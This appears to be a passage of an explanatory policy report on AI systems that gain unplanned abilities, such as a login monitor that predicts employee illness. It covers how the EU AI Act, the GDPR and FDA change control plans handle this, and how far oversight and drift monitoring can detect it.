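Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n. If a sample of 400 contains no cases, the true rate could still be about 0.75%, or 74 of the 9,800 people. A problem that affects one person in 1,000 would be absent from about two-thirds of such samples.

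An audit also needs records. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Providers and deployers will generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs help auditors reconstruct what a system did, but they are also new data that someone could use to make unplanned predictions.

*Article 72* of the EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, so a login monitor could perform well while becoming better at predicting illness. Providers must also check that their systems still comply with other requirements, including those on bias. These checks could expose this ability if they included a test for it.

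### Remove, restrict or adopt

The company could remove the signal by deleting the login hour and typing rhythm from the inputs. But a login at 3 am is also a useful sign of a stolen account, so the monitor might catch fewer thieves. Other inputs may also carry the same information, as they did in the kidney monitor after researchers removed the timestamp. If the company instead trained the network to hide illness, a later probe could still recover the information. The company would need to test the monitor again after either change.

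The company could instead leave the model unchanged and restrict its output. The security team would see an alert but no score, the system would delete each representation after use, and the contract would forbid use by the personnel department. These measures would make casual misuse harder, but an employer could still make similar predictions by combining its own login log with its sick-leave records, since the simple baseline predicted almost as well as the monitor.

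If the company adopts the signal, illness prediction becomes a new product with its own purpose, tests and legal basis. An occupational doctor might use it to offer help to employees who have agreed to take part. However, consent is a weak legal basis at work because employees may not feel free to refuse. Changing the purpose of a high-risk system generally makes it a new system that needs a new assessment, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128*.

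### Changes described in advance

Repeating the tests after each update to a system can reveal predictions that appeared or grew stronger with retraining, but it can miss changes that begin in another system. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update improves the first system but makes the second less reliable, even though nobody has altered the second system.

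Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43 exempts changes in systems that continue to learn if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them.

A login monitor that adapted to each employee's habits could qualify for that exemption if it were high-risk, but the exemption would not cover an ability that nobody had anticipated. However, discovering an ability may not count as a modification. If the monitor could already predict illness when the company sold it, neither the system nor its intended purpose has changed.

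Schnurr also finds the boundary unclear for ordinary updates. For example, an employer might retrain a hiring system on the latest year of applications and slightly change its accuracy for different groups. In the first assessment, providers can choose how broadly to describe future changes, which affects how often they need another assessment. Schnurr adds that the rule on changed purposes fits badly when an AI agent takes on an unassigned high-risk task, because nobody decided to change its use.

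The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Makers normally need new authorisation for significant changes. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the agency to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain:

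1. A description of each planned modification.
2. A protocol for making and testing it, including the data, the retraining method, the results that the new version must achieve, and how the maker will release it.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and together.

Suppose a maker sells software that detects sleep apnea. Its plan allows yearly retraining on recordings from new sensors, provided that the new version still detects at least 90% of cases. One year the retrained version also turns out to predict Parkinson's disease. The plan does not cover this ability, because the maker had not described it, set a required result for it or assessed its risks. Predicting Parkinson's would also be a new intended use, and plans are for changes that keep a device within its existing use. The maker would generally need a new submission before marketing the software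 for this purpose.

Because of the same limit, a developer who follows the plan may not discover the new ability. The retrained software passes if it detects apnea well enough, regardless of what else it has learned.

Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* reports that it is unclear how the AI Act's assessment rules and the EU's medical device rules apply together to devices that keep learning after sale.

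### What applies in December 2026

The EU delayed many of the high-risk rules in July 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 gives late technical standards and slow preparations in member states as reasons.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR rules on purpose and sensitive data | Applied since May 2018 |
| AI Act bans on workplace emotion inference and biometric sorting | Applied since 2 February 2025 |
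| Wider permission to use sensitive data to test for bias | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk rules for systems used in employment and other listed areas | Apply from 2 December 2027, delayed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028, delayed from 2 August 2027 |
| Commission guidance on post-market monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 |
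| FDA change control plans | Available for medical devices |

The duties on logging and post-market monitoring apply to high-risk systems, so in practice they depend on the later dates too.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems in listed areas already on the market before December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The amended Act refers to significant changes in their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. If a company sold a high-risk system in 2026 and discovered in 2028 that it could also predict illness, the discovery alone would probably not bring the system under these rules, though the GDPR would still apply.

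### Would anyone notice?

The AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, but oversight does not guarantee that someone will notice an undesigned prediction. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people failed to detect wrong outputs, failed to intervene effectively or introduced their own errors. It warns of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

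Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight. In the login example, a security analyst checks one alert at a time, and no single alert reveals a link with sick leave. An engineer with access to the right records could find the link by studying thousands of alerts. A compliance officer could require that search and insist on changes. Dividing oversight this way is sensible, but Gaube and colleagues propose a framework and do not measure how often these layers would catch an undesigned capability.

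Automatic monitoring has a similar gap. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 publications and found much more attention to performance and drift than to responsible use, which includes fairness and privacy. Drift is a change since training in the data or in their relationship to the outcome. Engineers often can't get true outcomes once a system is in use, so they commonly watch for changes in inputs or predictions instead.

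*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies and stresses that some shifts are harmless and some failures produce no detectable shift. In one example, visits to an online shop by younger users suddenly drop. The cause could be an advertising campaign aimed at older customers, a competitor's sale or a fault in the data, and staff can't tell which from the drift alert alone. Badly set thresholds can also produce so many alerts that staff stop paying attention.

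A drift alarm would not detect the login monitor's illness signal if it had been there since training. The alarm might go off if a new shift pattern changed the login hours, but that would not reveal the link with sick leave. Both reviews are indirect evidence, since they survey methods and do not test how often companies detect new capabilities.

### Strict purposes or room for discovery

Strict purpose limits protect people who did not expect a record to reveal their health. European data protection bodies took this approach to emotion recognition in a joint opinion that the Future of Privacy Forum describes. They called using emotion recognition "highly undesirable" and asked for a ban, with exceptions for specified uses such as health and research.

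A rule that allowed records to be used only for their original purpose would have blocked Google's flu estimates and SleepFM's use of sleep recordings to predict later disease. Nobody could have known the value of these uses without trying them. More permissive rules would allow such discoveries, but they could also let a personnel department predict resignations or illness from login records.

Much of the disagreement is about whether controls should apply before anyone looks for a prediction or only before someone acts on it. The GDPR offers a compromise by letting researchers study a new use under safeguards without permitting employers to adopt it. This works better for sleep recordings than for login logs, because patients might benefit from an earlier diagnosis and a research team can keep the data separate from anyone who makes decisions about those patients. An employer already holds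 the login log and can act on what it reveals, so the case for strict limits is stronger at work.

Song and Shmatikov argue that purpose limits cannot govern what a model learns, because nobody can list everything it has learned. Their experiments support that reason, since their gender classifier also learned to distinguish races, even when it had trained on faces of only one race.

Regulators can restrict what data a company collects and the purposes for which it trains a model, because people make those decisions and can document them. They can also ban specific uses and require tests for a short list of attributes, though the list will be incomplete. They could not enforce a requirement that a model learn nothing beyond its stated purpose.

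Besides restricting use, the contract has to limit who may hold the representations and for how long, because Song and Shmatikov also showed that someone else can extract sensitive attributes from a representation. If the login company sent its representations to a contractor, the contractor could train its own probe for illness, even if the company had never used them to detect illness.
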